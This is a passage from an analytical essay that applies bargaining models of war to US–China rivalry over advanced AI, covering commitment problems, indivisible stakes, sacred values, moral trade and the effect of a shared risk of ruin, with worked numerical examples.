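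Better defences would reduce this temptation. Mazarr proposes spreading AI facilities out, hiding or hardening them, and keeping enough spare capacity to recover. In the calculation above, this lowers the chance that B's sabotage will succeed. But B would still fear that A will become too strong, so it would also need ways to protect itself against a stronger A. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States both make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead.

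### The leader may attack too

A leader whose rivals are catching up is also a declining side. Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning now, but B will soon be equally strong. A can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from a war today. Once B catches up, it will insist on at least 0.4, leaving A with no more than 0.6. A therefore does better to fight while it is ahead, even though B has done nothing but make progress.

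Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three ways the pursuit of AGI might lead to preventive war and judge the probability low. But they think a state is more likely to start such a war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. So although a narrow lead gives the follower less to fear, it may make the leader feel that it has little time left to use its advantage.

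### A race modelled as a prisoner's dilemma

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as two players choosing how to treat each other's progress. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma. Both players would gain from cooperating, which produces the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage because it leaves each better off whatever the other does.

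For example, suppose mutual cooperation gives each side 3 and mutual sabotage gives each 1. A side that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 4 and leaves the rival with 0. Each side then gains by choosing sabotage, whether it expects the other to cooperate or not. (The payoffs are ours.)

Root adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Repetition often helps rivals cooperate, but it gives little protection if cheating can leave the other side too weak to respond, as with Fearon's gunslingers.

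In the final version, the two countries also face growing risks from the misuse and spread of AI, and from systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Root finds that these shared risks could lead them to cooperate to prevent the spread of dangerous AI. An earlier report from RAND, a US research organisation, similarly treats the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks.

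The two sides in Root's simplest game can't make an enforceable agreement, so the outcome depends on the payoffs. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons limit what an AI leader can gain, the payoff from sabotaging a cooperative rival may be smaller than Root assumes. In our example, cooperation becomes stable if that payoff falls from 4 to below 3, because neither side would then gain by sabotaging a rival that cooperates. Mutual sabotage would also remain stable, so each side would need a reason to expect the other to cooperate.

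### Chips and models as strategic territory

A leader in AI could try to prevent an attack by sharing its chips or models. Like territory given as compensation, these would give the rival a source of power that it may later use to demand more. Mueller argues that sharing AI technology may make a rival less hostile but will also tend to make it better able to attack.

The transfer therefore can't be too small or too large. Suppose A and B will split equally whatever they save by avoiding war. In the running example, a peaceful deal gives each side 0.8 times its chance of winning a war, plus 0.1. Each could get 0.4 by fighting today, so each will choose peace now only if it expects at least a 37.5% chance of winning in future. If A is about to reach 80%, it has to share enough to bring its own chance down to 62.5% or less, but it will not share so much that its chance falls below 37.5%.

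Computing power may be easier to share in the right amount, because A can adjust the number of chips it provides. A can also keep the chips at home and let B use them remotely, but it could then cut off B's access as soon as it no longer feared an attack. If A instead gives B a copy of a powerful model, A cannot take it back, which makes the model a stronger guarantee for B and a greater risk for A. Both kinds of concession lose value as technology improves, so B may soon depend on A's willingness to share the next generation.

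### What would make a promise credible?

In the running example, B expects 0.4 from war and fears being left with 0.36. A can therefore prevent an attack by promising B another 0.04 a period, which still gives B less than an equal share. A would keep that promise if breaking it carried a penalty larger than 0.04. But if A were about to gain a decisive advantage and could take everything at no cost, the penalty would have to exceed 0.4. The remedies below are therefore more plausible for moderate shifts in power than for overwhelming ones.

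Sharing the income from AI does not by itself solve the problem, since A can stop paying once it is strong. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the recipient behaves well. Such rewards give B a reason not to attack, but B also needs a reason to expect that A will keep paying. A promise to transfer chips or technology in stages has the same weakness. If A promises five yearly transfers but will be dominant after two years, B can count on only the first two. Staging works better if A must complete each transfer before it can take the next step in its own development.

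Shared ownership helps only if the owners can enforce their rights. If B owns shares in one of A's AI companies, A's government could seize those shares. B would have a stronger guarantee if it could physically stop the company from operating, for example because essential chips were on B's territory. Mueller suggests that an international AI project might reassure China even if China were not a member, as long as the other members seemed able to restrain the United States.

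Mutual vulnerability changes A's incentives more directly, because A would suffer if it broke its promise. On Fearon's account, nuclear weapons already have this effect where nuclear states' most important interests are at stake. But mutual vulnerability works only while B can still inflict enough harm. Mueller notes that a country cannot make its AI industry as safe as possible from attack and also leave it vulnerable to reassure a rival.

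Brundage proposes outside enforcement, in which countries and companies would get advanced chips, design tools and large-scale cloud computing only if they met agreed safety and security standards. Auditors would check compliance, and suppliers might be able to switch off chips remotely after a confirmed breach. Further penalties could include tariffs, financial sanctions and, in extreme cases, military action by a group of complying states. Unlike MAIM, this scheme would specify in advance which standards a state had to break before others acted.

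The threat to withhold chips could restrain a state that depends on foreign suppliers, but it would have less effect on a state that controlled the supply. That state may well be the leader whose promises others doubt. The remaining penalties would then depend on other countries being willing and able to act together against it.

Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. The promises would be easier to keep if attacks had little chance of success, which is one reason he emphasizes resilience so much. His proposal restrains the side that might attack, but it does not stop the country that is ahead from exploiting its advantage later. Delaney is interested in using AI lie detection to check whether leaders intend to follow the treaties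 they sign, but even a perfect lie detector would reveal only what they intend at the time.

Firms can usually make stronger promises to each other than states can. A company that is falling behind can sell itself to the leader, buy shares in it or sign a licensing agreement, and a court can enforce the contract after the leader has grown stronger. Court enforcement works less well if a breach is hard to prove or the firms answer to different governments. It could fail altogether if a firm became powerful enough to defy the courts.

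Firms may also accept restrictions because they profit from them. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading companies and states that would agree on ways to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members might gain access to valuable markets and government resources, which they would lose by leaving. This would give a company reason to keep complying, unless its lead became so large that it could earn more outside the cartel.

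## What if the stake cannot be divided?

Every deal so far has given each side a share of the stake. In the running example, each side expects 0.4 from war, so both prefer any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. But if one side must have everything and the other nothing, A's share x can only be 0 or 1. Both values are outside that range, so the side that gets nothing would rather fight.

Fearon accepts the logic of this explanation. If an issue allows only a few settlements, it may happen that none of them falls within the bargaining range. Low costs of fighting and some bad luck are then enough for war. To see where luck comes in, suppose the stake is a group of equally valuable islands. A and B can split two islands evenly, or four. With three islands, A must take either a third or two thirds of the total, and neither lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Once each island is worth less than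 a fifth of the total, some division always works, because the range is a fifth wide. (The islands are our own illustration.)

Slantchev makes the same point by changing his example of a $10 billion territory. A still needs at least $4.5 billion to prefer peace, and B at least $2.5 billion, but now all the value is in an oil well worth $8 billion and a river worth $2 billion. If A takes the well, B gets only the river and would rather fight. If B takes the well, A would rather fight. Peace would still save $3 billion, but no border gives both sides enough to prefer it.

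### Money, turns and lots

Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes cause many wars. Most disputes involve several issues, so a side that gives way on one can gain on another. One side can also pay the other. In Slantchev's example, A could take the well and pay B $1 billion, which would leave A with $7 billion and B with $3 billion. The two could also set up a joint oil company and give B a tenth of it, leaving A with $7.2 billion and B with $2.8 billion.

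States have made such bargains. Before the age of nationalism, princes often bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States bought Alaska from Russia and Louisiana from France, and Fearon notes that US senators' military threats apparently made Napoleon keener to sell. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, but the two countries still went to war.

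If an issue really has only two possible outcomes, the parties can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided costly wars by holding lotteries to decide which family gets a construction contract.

Governments seldom do anything like this. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon supposes that nobody proposed letting the candidates alternate, with perhaps three years for the Hapsburg and one for the Hohenzollern. Alternation was possible in principle, but it would have broken so many conventions that no government could have made it work at home. Nationalism similarly made it harder for leaders in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to trade provinces than it had been for earlier rulers, partly because their own publics objected.

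Fearon concludes that many issues may be indivisible in practice, but usually because domestic politics or some other obstacle prevents a compromise. He cites James Morrow, who attributes states' frequent failure to link one issue to another to private information.

Slantchev's best candidate for an issue with no middle ground is the dispute over prisoners in the talks to end the Korean War. The Americans wanted to let North Korean prisoners choose whether to go home, and the North Koreans wanted all of them back. Letting half the prisoners choose and forcing the other half to return would have been morally absurd. The final agreement largely followed the American position. So even an all-or-nothing issue need not prevent a settlement if one side cares enough about the rest of the deal to give way.

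The remedies also depend on promises. Once A controls the oil well, it can stop paying B or seize B's shares in the company. A deal that seems to solve indivisibility may therefore fail for the same reason as a rising state's promise to share its future gains.

### A coin toss is better than a war

Powell goes further than Fearon and argues that a deal better than war exists even if the parties cannot split the stake, pay for it or link it to anything else. In a war, A gets the stake with probability p, B gets it with probability 1 − p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of its value. The two sides could instead hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the damage. A would then expect p rather than p(1 − d), and B would expect 1 − p rather than (1 − p)(1 − d). In the running example, a fair coin toss is worth 0.5 to each side, while war is worth 0.4.

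Powell shows that this holds however complicated the conflict is. If both sides know all the relevant facts, they can work out how likely each is to end up with the stake and how much of its value they will lose in the conflict. A lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting the stake, without those losses, is better for both than fighting.

The two sides need to agree on the odds of winning a war. If each believes it has a 70% chance, each values war at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Each would then need at least a 56% chance of winning a lottery to accept it, and no lottery can give both sides that much. Private information can therefore rule out a lottery just as it can rule out an ordinary division.

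The harder problem is getting the loser to accept the result of the toss. The loser has 0 and could expect 0.4 from fighting, so it will fight if it still can. Both sides can foresee this, so neither can count on keeping the prize if it wins. Powell compares the problem to a contract dispute. Two firms may prefer arbitration to an expensive lawsuit if both give them about the same chance of winning, but arbitration is of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling and go to court.

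Powell therefore treats indivisibility as a commitment problem, which leaves two rationalist explanations for war instead of three. This departs from Fearon less than it seems to, because Powell drew on Fearon's own suggestion of lotteries. But it does mean that a new way to allocate the stake won't help unless something makes the loser accept the result, such as the prospect of a war so damaging that losing peacefully is better.

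The prospect of another draw can also persuade the loser to accept the result. Suppose A and B hold a fair lottery every year for a contract worth 1, and a war would give the winner every future contract, less the fifth that the war destroys. A side that loses this year's draw gets nothing now but expects 0.5 a year afterwards. If it values a contract next year at δ times the same contract this year, accepting the result is worth 0.5δ a year on average, against 0.4 from fighting, so it will accept if δ is at least 0.8. This may be one reason lotteries suit construction contracts better than thrones, since a family that loses one contract can hope for the next.

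Taking turns is easier to sustain than drawing lots, because the side that misses out this year is certain of its turn next year. With the same numbers, waiting is worth δ/(1 + δ), which is at least 0.4 if δ is at least about 0.67. But δ/(1 + δ) never exceeds 0.5. If holding the stake gives the incumbent more than a 62.5% chance of winning a war, fighting is worth more than 0.5 and the incumbent will refuse to hand over, however patient it is. Turns therefore work badly for stakes that are sources of power. (These calculations are ours.)

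### Sides that enjoy a gamble

Two sides that like risk may find no division acceptable, as with the leaders described earlier who value a share x at x². A war at even odds that destroys a fifth of the value of victory gives each leader an expected value of 0.4, while an even split gives each only 0.25.

A coin toss for everything is worth 0.5 to each side, so Powell's argument applies here too. The loser would again rather fight than accept the result. Powell credits Fearon with pointing out to him privately that the argument extends to this case.

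The same mathematics describes a side that has no love of gambling but finds half of the stake nearly useless. Half a bridge is worth less than half as much as a whole one, even to a very cautious owner. What matters is how the value of a share rises with its size:

| How a side values a share x | Value of an even split | Share needed to match war | Divisions that keep the peace (A's share) |
|---|---|---|---|
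| Each extra unit adds less (√x) | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.16 to 0.84 |
| Each extra unit adds the same (x) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Each extra unit adds more (x²) | 0.25 | 0.63 | None |

In every row, war is worth 0.4 to each side and a fair coin toss for the stake is worth 0.5. Both sides do better to split the stake than to toss for it when each extra unit is worth less than the last. If each extra unit is worth more than the last, they do better to toss, but then they need some way to make the loser accept the result.

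### Who makes a stake indivisible?

A leader can make a stake indivisible on purpose. Slantchev gives the example of an Israeli government that calls Jerusalem an "eternal and indivisible" part of the country. If the government has made itself unable to accept less, perhaps by requiring a referendum that would probably fail, a rival that wants to avoid war has to give way. In the running example, A could gain by making itself unable to accept less than 0.59, because B would still prefer 0.41 to war. But if B does the same, their minimum demands add up to 1.18, which is more than the whole stake of 1.

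The political scientist Stacie Goddard thinks leaders can also end up in this position by accident. In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), she argues that whether territory appears indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims. Leaders choose justifications that will help them bargain. But an argument that appeals to some groups may put off others, and it can lock leaders into positions where they cannot recognise any rival claim as legitimate. She applies this to Jerusalem, Ireland, Kosovo and Kashmir. In a passage quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), she adds Taiwan and calls indivisible territory "a social construct".

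Ron Hassner puts more weight on belief. According to his web page *holy places*, sacred sites are especially prone to conflict because religious and political leaders both value them and nobody can divide them. His cases include the failure to settle the status of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, which led to clashes in 2000, and the dispute at Ayodhya in India, where the mosque was destroyed in 1992. He also describes successful compromises in Jerusalem in 1967 and Mecca in 1979, so a sacred site does not always rule out an agreement. Powell reports Hassner's further argument that the longer a dispute over a territory lasts, the more people see the territory as indivisible. If so, delay can make a compromise harder.

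In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, Richard Sosis is more optimistic about conflicts over sacred land. He draws on evolutionary and cognitive studies of religion to argue that such land can be divided. If it could not, he notes, disputes over it should turn into military conflict sooner than other disputes and be harder to settle.

Powell also cites Monica Toft, who attributes ethnic violence to the indivisibility of territory. He accepts that states may bargain harder over some issues than others, but he doesn't think this explains war, because a lottery would still be better for both sides than fighting.

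That reply assumes the parties care only about who gets the stake, but they may also care about how it is allocated. Many people would find it outrageous to toss a coin for a holy city, and the winner might feel it had gained less than if it had conquered the city. Suppose this dislike lowers the lottery's value to each side by k. In the running example, the lottery is then worth 0.5 − k, and it beats war only if k is below 0.1. Powell's result is therefore less general than it seems, because it can fail when the procedure itself offends people.

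### When a better offer makes things worse

Offering money can also cause offence. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested whether material incentives make people more willing to compromise over things they hold sacred. Earlier laboratory experiments, mostly on North American students, had suggested that people give up supposedly sacred commitments if offered enough in return. This study instead surveyed people with a direct interest in a real conflict: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

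All the participants opposed compromise on the issues, but some merely had a strong preference, while others would never trade the issue away, whatever the benefit to their people. The researchers called the second group "moral absolutists". Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. One set of deals for the students looked like this:

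| Version | Terms |
|---|---|
| Basic deal | Two states, with Palestinians giving up sovereignty over East Jerusalem |
| With a material incentive | The same, and Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years |
| With a symbolic concession | The same, and Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The payment reduced opposition among participants who were not absolutists, as the bargaining model predicts. Absolutists reported more anger and disgust, and more support for violent opposition, when the deal included money. The same happened with settlers, who read about giving up 99% of the West Bank, with or without $1 billion a year from the United States for a century, and with absolutist refugees. In some versions the incentive was a life free from war, so cash was not the only incentive that caused offense.

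Symbolic concessions worked better. Among absolutist students, Israel's concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. With a hypothetical 30% reacting that way otherwise, the share would drop to about 18%. Among settlers, a Palestinian concession cut the odds of intense support for violence by about three quarters. Participants did not think these concessions made the deals more likely to succeed, so the effect apparently did not come from greater trust that the other side would comply.

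The deals were hypothetical, and the survey measured what people said they felt, not what they or their leaders would do. People who are less angry about a deal may still reject it. But the result matters for Fearon's argument because he expects side payments to work more widely than any other remedy. If a payment makes a deal worth less to the people who receive it, a larger payment will move the two sides further from agreement. Linking issues may still help if each side gives up something it also considers sacred.

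Leaders sometimes describe such an exchange themselves. In interviews in 2006, a Hamas spokesman told the researchers that an Israeli apology for 1948 would have to come before talks on the right of return. A retired Israeli general said Israel could deal with Hamas once Hamas recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Scott Atran and Robert Axelrod draw on the same surveys and interviews with leaders to suggest how negotiators could reframe such values so that they no longer block a settlement.

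A technology can become sacred too. Atran, quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), reports that material offers also backfired over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first. If a public came to see its country's own advanced AI as sacred, an offer of income from another country's AI might make that public less willing to compromise.

### Which AI-era stakes can be shared out?

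The stakes in a dispute over AI differ in how easily the parties could share them. The following classification is ours.

| Stake | How the parties could share it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | By number of chips or hours of use | Chips also make their owner stronger |
| Income from AI | In money or company shares | The payer may stop paying |
| Resources in space | By region | Both may want the same few places |
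| One dominant AI system | Through joint control | Either side may block its use or seize it |
| Military primacy | Neither side has it | Each fears the other will break the parity |
| Rules that apply everywhere | By compromising on their content | An exception anywhere may defeat the purpose |

Computing power and income are the easiest to divide. There are enough chips to split in almost any proportion, and money can be split even more finely. A single large data centre is harder to divide if only a cluster above a certain size can train the best models, because half of it might then be worth much less than half of the whole. The parties could instead each use the full cluster for part of the year, but the side whose territory it is on would have to be willing to hand it over on time.

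Two governments cannot divide a dominant AI system, but they could share the income from it and require joint approval for any important use. Each would then have a veto, and deadlock could waste much of the system's value. They could also draw lots for control. If the system made the winner too strong to attack, the loser would have to comply, which removes Powell's obstacle. But the loser might attack after the draw, before the winner took control. Once the winner had control, the loser would depend entirely on the winner's restraint.

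Military primacy is a relative position, so two rivals cannot both have it, but they can agree to parity, where neither does. In the running example, a side is better off with parity than war if it values parity more than 0.4 times as much as primacy. A state that mainly wants to avoid being dominated should value parity much more than that, but a state that wants to dominate others may not. Whether rivals can agree to parity may therefore depend on why they want primacy.

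How well a rule can be divided depends largely on what it is meant to prevent. Suppose A wants to stop people from mistreating digital minds, AI systems that may be capable of suffering. If A and B divide territory and the rule covers half of these minds, it achieves about half of what A wants. But if A wants to prevent anyone from building an AI that could escape control and threaten everyone, a rule that covers half the world may achieve almost nothing. In both cases, A and B can still bargain over how strict the rule is, when it starts and what B gets for accepting it.

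### Values that leave room for trade

Whether rivals can share the future also depends on what they want to do with it. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls an exchange "moral trade" if it leaves both parties thinking that the world is better or that they have met their moral obligations more fully. He contrasts this with ordinary trade, in which each party thinks that its own position has improved.

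*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines how far such trade could go in a future with advanced AI. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to such a future. In their example, a large group wants a pleasant society by ordinary moral standards, and a smaller one wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other galaxies within reach, each gets close to the best future it can imagine.

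The deal works because the first group's wants have a limit. Suppose the Milky Way alone gives that group 0.9 of the value it would get from everything, while the second group loses almost nothing by giving up one galaxy. A peaceful deal is then worth about 1.9 to the two groups combined. A war at even odds that destroys a fifth of the value would be worth 0.8, so peace saves about 1.1. If both groups valued every galaxy equally and wanted incompatible things, peace would be worth 1 in total and would save only 0.2. (The numbers are ours.)

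Parties can also trade if they value different places, care differently about when they get resources, or have different attitudes to risk. Sometimes the same resources can satisfy both parties. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might build a society whose members have plenty of both.

They are much less hopeful about values that do not discount the future and are linear in resources, meaning that each extra galaxy is worth as much as the last. Two parties with such values will each want to use everything in one particular way, and a compromise may give neither much more than it could achieve with its own share. Similar values can make this worse. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, they have less to trade with each other than either has with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

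Parties with linear values can still prefer a deal to war. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a trade with what each party could do alone with its own resources, whereas the bargaining model compares a deal with fighting. Annie and Bob may have no reason to trade, but each can still build temples on their own planets, and both lose if they fight. With linear values, the bargaining range is exactly as wide as the fraction of the resources that war would destroy. The danger is greater when each additional unit of resources is worth more than the last, as when a party needs nearly everything to achieve its aim or thinks that a majority of the resources will bring control of the rest.

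Diminishing value makes agreement easier, but this effect may fade as people become very rich. Most people today care much more about their first million dollars than their hundredth. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that very rich people may turn to the wants that are hardest to satisfy, which could make their values closer to linear. If so, an early bargain could give many people most of what they want, but the same people might find it harder to agree once they were rich. An early bargain would still have to survive every later shift in power.

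In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn about threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources. Bob may end up worse off than if Alice had never existed, even if he hands them over and she keeps her word. A global rule against such threats would protect him, but Alice has no reason to agree to one without compensation. Rules can also prevent trades, for example when a majority bans something that it cares little about and a minority values highly.

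MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligence could make contracts that nobody can break. Such a contract would solve the problem Powell identified, because it could hold the loser of a coin toss to the result. Rivals could then negotiate even over a throne or a dominant AI system, at least if they didn't object to a coin toss. But the contract would come too late for a dispute over who controls the first superintelligence, so those rivals would need some other way to enforce a deal.

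## Does a more destructive conflict make agreement more likely?

Rivals who cannot bind each other may still keep a deal because they fear what would follow if it collapsed, but the prospect of a more destructive war makes agreement more likely only if it removes the obstacle they face. In the bargaining model, the range of deals that both sides prefer to war is as wide as the fraction of the stake that war would destroy, so a worse war leaves more room to agree. But rational rivals who fight usually do so even though such deals exist, because one of them asks for too much, cannot trust the other's later promises, or has lost a lottery for the stake and has nothing to gain by accepting the result.

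### A risk of losing everything

Suppose conflict carries a probability q of joint ruin, which destroys everything for both sides. Nuclear war is the familiar example. A struggle over AI might carry a similar risk if each side rushed to use systems it could not control. If ruin does not happen, the war destroys a fifth of the stake, as in the running example. On average 0.8(1 − q) of the stake survives, so

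d = 1 − 0.8(1 − q).

If q is 0.3, d is 0.44. Each side's disagreement point falls from 0.4 to 0.28, and the bargaining range runs from 0.28 to 0.72, which makes it more than twice as wide as before. (This extension of Powell's model is ours, and so are the calculations below unless a source is named.)

Joint ruin destroys the whole prize however large it is, so it matters just as much when the prize grows, while a fixed amount of ordinary damage matters less. If the prize becomes ten times as valuable and the ordinary damage stays the same, the total loss as a share of the prize falls only from 0.44 to about 0.31 when the probability of joint ruin, q, is 0.3. If advanced AI makes the future far more valuable, a modest chance of losing all of it may widen the bargaining range more than a great deal of ordinary destruction would.

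Danger adds to the incentive to agree only if an agreement would remove it. Two governments might sign a treaty to share the income from AI but keep building the same dangerous systems. If ruin has probability r even under the deal, peace is worth 1 − r. Conflict is worth 0.8(1 − q), so it destroys a share of peace's value equal to 1 − 0.8(1 − q)/(1 − r).

| Risk of ruin in a conflict (q) | Risk of ruin under a deal (r) | Share of peacetime value that conflict destroys |
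|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.44 | 0 |

A danger that is the same in war and peace gives the rivals no additional reason to agree. If peace is dangerous enough, there is no settlement that both sides prefer to war. Coe, in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, calls this "costly peace" and argues that some wars leave both sides better off, on average, than peace would.

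### Why A asks for more

Take the earlier game in which only B knows its own cost of war. A's cost is 0.1, B's is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.4, and A's best demand of 0.65 leads to war 37.5% of the time. Making war costlier can lower that risk, raise it or leave it alone:

| Change | A's demand | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 37.5% |
| A's cost doubles | 0.60 | 25% |
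| B's possible costs double | 0.85 | about 44% |
| Both sides' costs double | 0.80 | 37.5% |
| Each side's cost rises by 0.1, and both know it | 0.65 | 12.5% |
| Both know of a 20% risk of joint ruin | 0.62 | about 6% |
| Both know of a 30% risk of joint ruin | 0.65 | 0% |

Doubling both sides' costs leaves the risk of conflict at 37.5%, because A responds by demanding more. The most resolved B still has a cost of zero, so the highest demand that every version of B would accept is still 0.5. But most other versions of B would now concede much more than before, so A raises its demand from 0.65 to 0.80, which exactly cancels the effect of the higher costs. Trebling the costs also leaves the risk at 37.5%. The risk falls only once costs exceed about 3.3 times their original level, because A cannot demand more than the whole stake.

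In the general condition in Fearon's appendix, A avoids all risk of war only if h(0) is greater than 1/c_A, where h(0) measures how densely B's possible costs cluster near zero. In the example, h(0) is 2.5 and 1/c_A is 10. Doubling both sides' costs halves both numbers, so A comes no closer to making the safe demand.

A known risk of ruin lowers what even the most resolved B can expect from war. With q at 0.2, a B with no other costs values war at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so A can safely demand 0.6. A also has more to lose by fighting, since its own payoff from war falls from 0.4 to 0.32. And A is less uncertain about B, whose possible payoffs from war now span 0.32 instead of 0.4. Each of these changes makes it less attractive for A to demand more than the safe amount. Once q reaches about 0.23, A demands only the safe amount.

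With q at 0.3, the safe demand is 0.65. A demanded the same amount when there was no risk of ruin, but now every B accepts it. B does worse under this peace, getting 0.35 for certain compared with about 0.38 on average in the original game, while A's payoff rises from 0.556 to 0.65.

The result therefore depends on the size of the known cost of war relative to what one side is hiding. This also applies when the secret is about strength. In the earlier example, where only A knows whether its AI gives it a 50% or a 90% chance of winning, B makes a low offer that leads to war half the time. If both sides also know that war carries a risk of ruin above one in six, B does better to make an offer that even a strong A will accept.

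Lost trade is another cost that both sides can often see. *Opportunity Costs and the Probability of War in an Incomplete Information Game* (Polachek and Xiang, 2010) finds that gains from trade make war less likely when states lack information about each other. The table suggests that not every kind of cost has this effect, because A may grow bolder if war becomes costlier only for B. But if B comes to care twice as much about the stake, its costs halve relative to the stake and the risk of war falls to 25%. This fits *High Valuations, Uncertainty, and War* (Malone and Spaniel, 2021), which finds that higher valuations can reduce the risk of war.

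### When only one side is afraid

These gains require both sides to believe in the danger and each to know that the other does. Suppose A thinks the risk of ruin is 30% and assumes that B agrees. A demands 0.65, expecting every possible B to accept. But if B thinks ruin is impossible, it will fight whenever its cost of fighting is below 0.15, which happens 37.5% of the time. The risk of war then returns to its original level. If A is right about the danger, each war now has a 30% chance of destroying everything, so the overall probability of ruin is about 11%.

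If A knows that B dismisses the danger, it will demand only 0.59. A frightened B can therefore gain 0.06 by persuading A that it is not frightened, so B's claims that the danger is exaggerated are not credible. If A thinks B is equally likely to be frightened or fearless, it still demands 0.65, and the probability of war is about 19%.

This problem could be serious for AI, because there are no past struggles over superintelligence from which to estimate the risk of ruin. Two governments might in good faith draw different conclusions from the same thin evidence. Each might also suspect the other of publicly exaggerating the danger to slow its rival down, or of bluffing when it publicly expresses confidence. Evidence that both governments trust would therefore help peace more than a frightening estimate that only one of them believes.

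### Who gets what peace saves?

When power is shifting, the declining side needs to know what it will receive after the shift. In the running example, A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.8. Without a risk of ruin, a patient B attacks first. If that risk, q, is 0.3, B can expect 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28 per period from attacking now.

If B sets the later terms, it will offer A only what A could get by fighting, which is 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.448. B keeps 0.552 a period, far more than the 0.28 it would get by attacking, so it has no reason to attack. But if A sets the later terms, it will leave B with only what B could get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.112. A patient B will therefore attack now, even though the attack has a 30% chance of destroying everything.

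In general, let s be the share of the bargaining surplus that B will receive. After the shift, B gets its war payoff plus its share of the surplus, so peace holds between patient rivals if

(1 − p − Δ)(1 − d) + s·d ≥ (1 − p)(1 − d),

which simplifies to

s·d ≥ Δ(1 − d).

The left side is what B gains from the surplus, and the right side is what it loses through the shift in power. Setting s to 1 gives Powell's condition for preventive war.

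| Risk of ruin (q) | Fraction that war destroys (d) | Smallest share of the surplus that keeps B at peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | No share is enough |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 20% |

If the two sides will split the surplus evenly, a risk of ruin of about 22% is enough to keep the peace. If B will receive all of it, about 4% is enough. If B will receive none of it, no risk short of certain ruin is enough. In that case, a more destructive war makes attacking now less attractive to B, but it also weakens B's threat to fight later, which is all that protects B's future share. The two lose value in the same proportion, so B still compares half of what war would leave, if it attacks now, with a fifth of it, if it waits.

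An impatient B may still accept peace, because A can offer it all of today's benefit. If q is 0.3 and A sets the later terms, this works when B weights the next period below about 0.81.

To keep the peace, the danger also has to last. Suppose war today carries a 30% risk of ruin, but A's AI will later give A defences that remove the risk. If the two sides split the later surplus evenly, B will get 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.26 a period. B expects 0.28 from attacking now, so it attacks. If the danger lasted, B would get about 0.33 and would not attack. And if A gains a decisive strategic advantage and can take everything without a fight, there will be no later surplus for B to share.

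A shared risk of ruin does more to discourage preemptive war. In the running example, no division can keep the peace if striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to more than 62.5%. With a 30% risk of ruin, that threshold rises to 89%. But this assumes that the attacker runs the same risk as the victim. If a first strike would win 65% of the time and also remove the danger by disarming the victim, it would be worth 0.52 to either side, and again no division would keep the peace.

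### A single loss and a long future

Even a terrible war may look like a small loss to a side that cares about the distant future because, as Powell pointed out, a one-time loss is small next to an endless stream of benefits. Suppose the stake yields a benefit of 1 every year and war inflicts a one-time loss of 1 on each side. If both sides value next year's benefit at 90% of this year's, the whole stream of benefits is worth 10, and the combined loss of 2 is a fifth of it. At 99%, the stream is worth 100, and the same loss is only a fiftieth of it.

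In Fearon's model of preventive war, even a high cost of war may not prevent an attack. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and A sets the terms of any agreement. If next year's benefit is worth 0.9 times this year's, B will be deterred from attacking now only if its cost of war is at least 4 years' benefit. If next year's benefit is worth 0.99 times this year's, the cost must be at least 49 years' benefit, when B could expect to win 50 years' benefit before subtracting that cost.

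Joint ruin differs from temporary damage because it ends the stream of benefits permanently. A 30% chance of ruin reduces the expected value of war by 30%, however patient the sides are. Damage that people can repair within a decade may do little to restrain rivals competing for control of the long-term future, though it would restrain them more if the leaders who decide on war care mainly about the next few years.

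### Stakes that one side must lose

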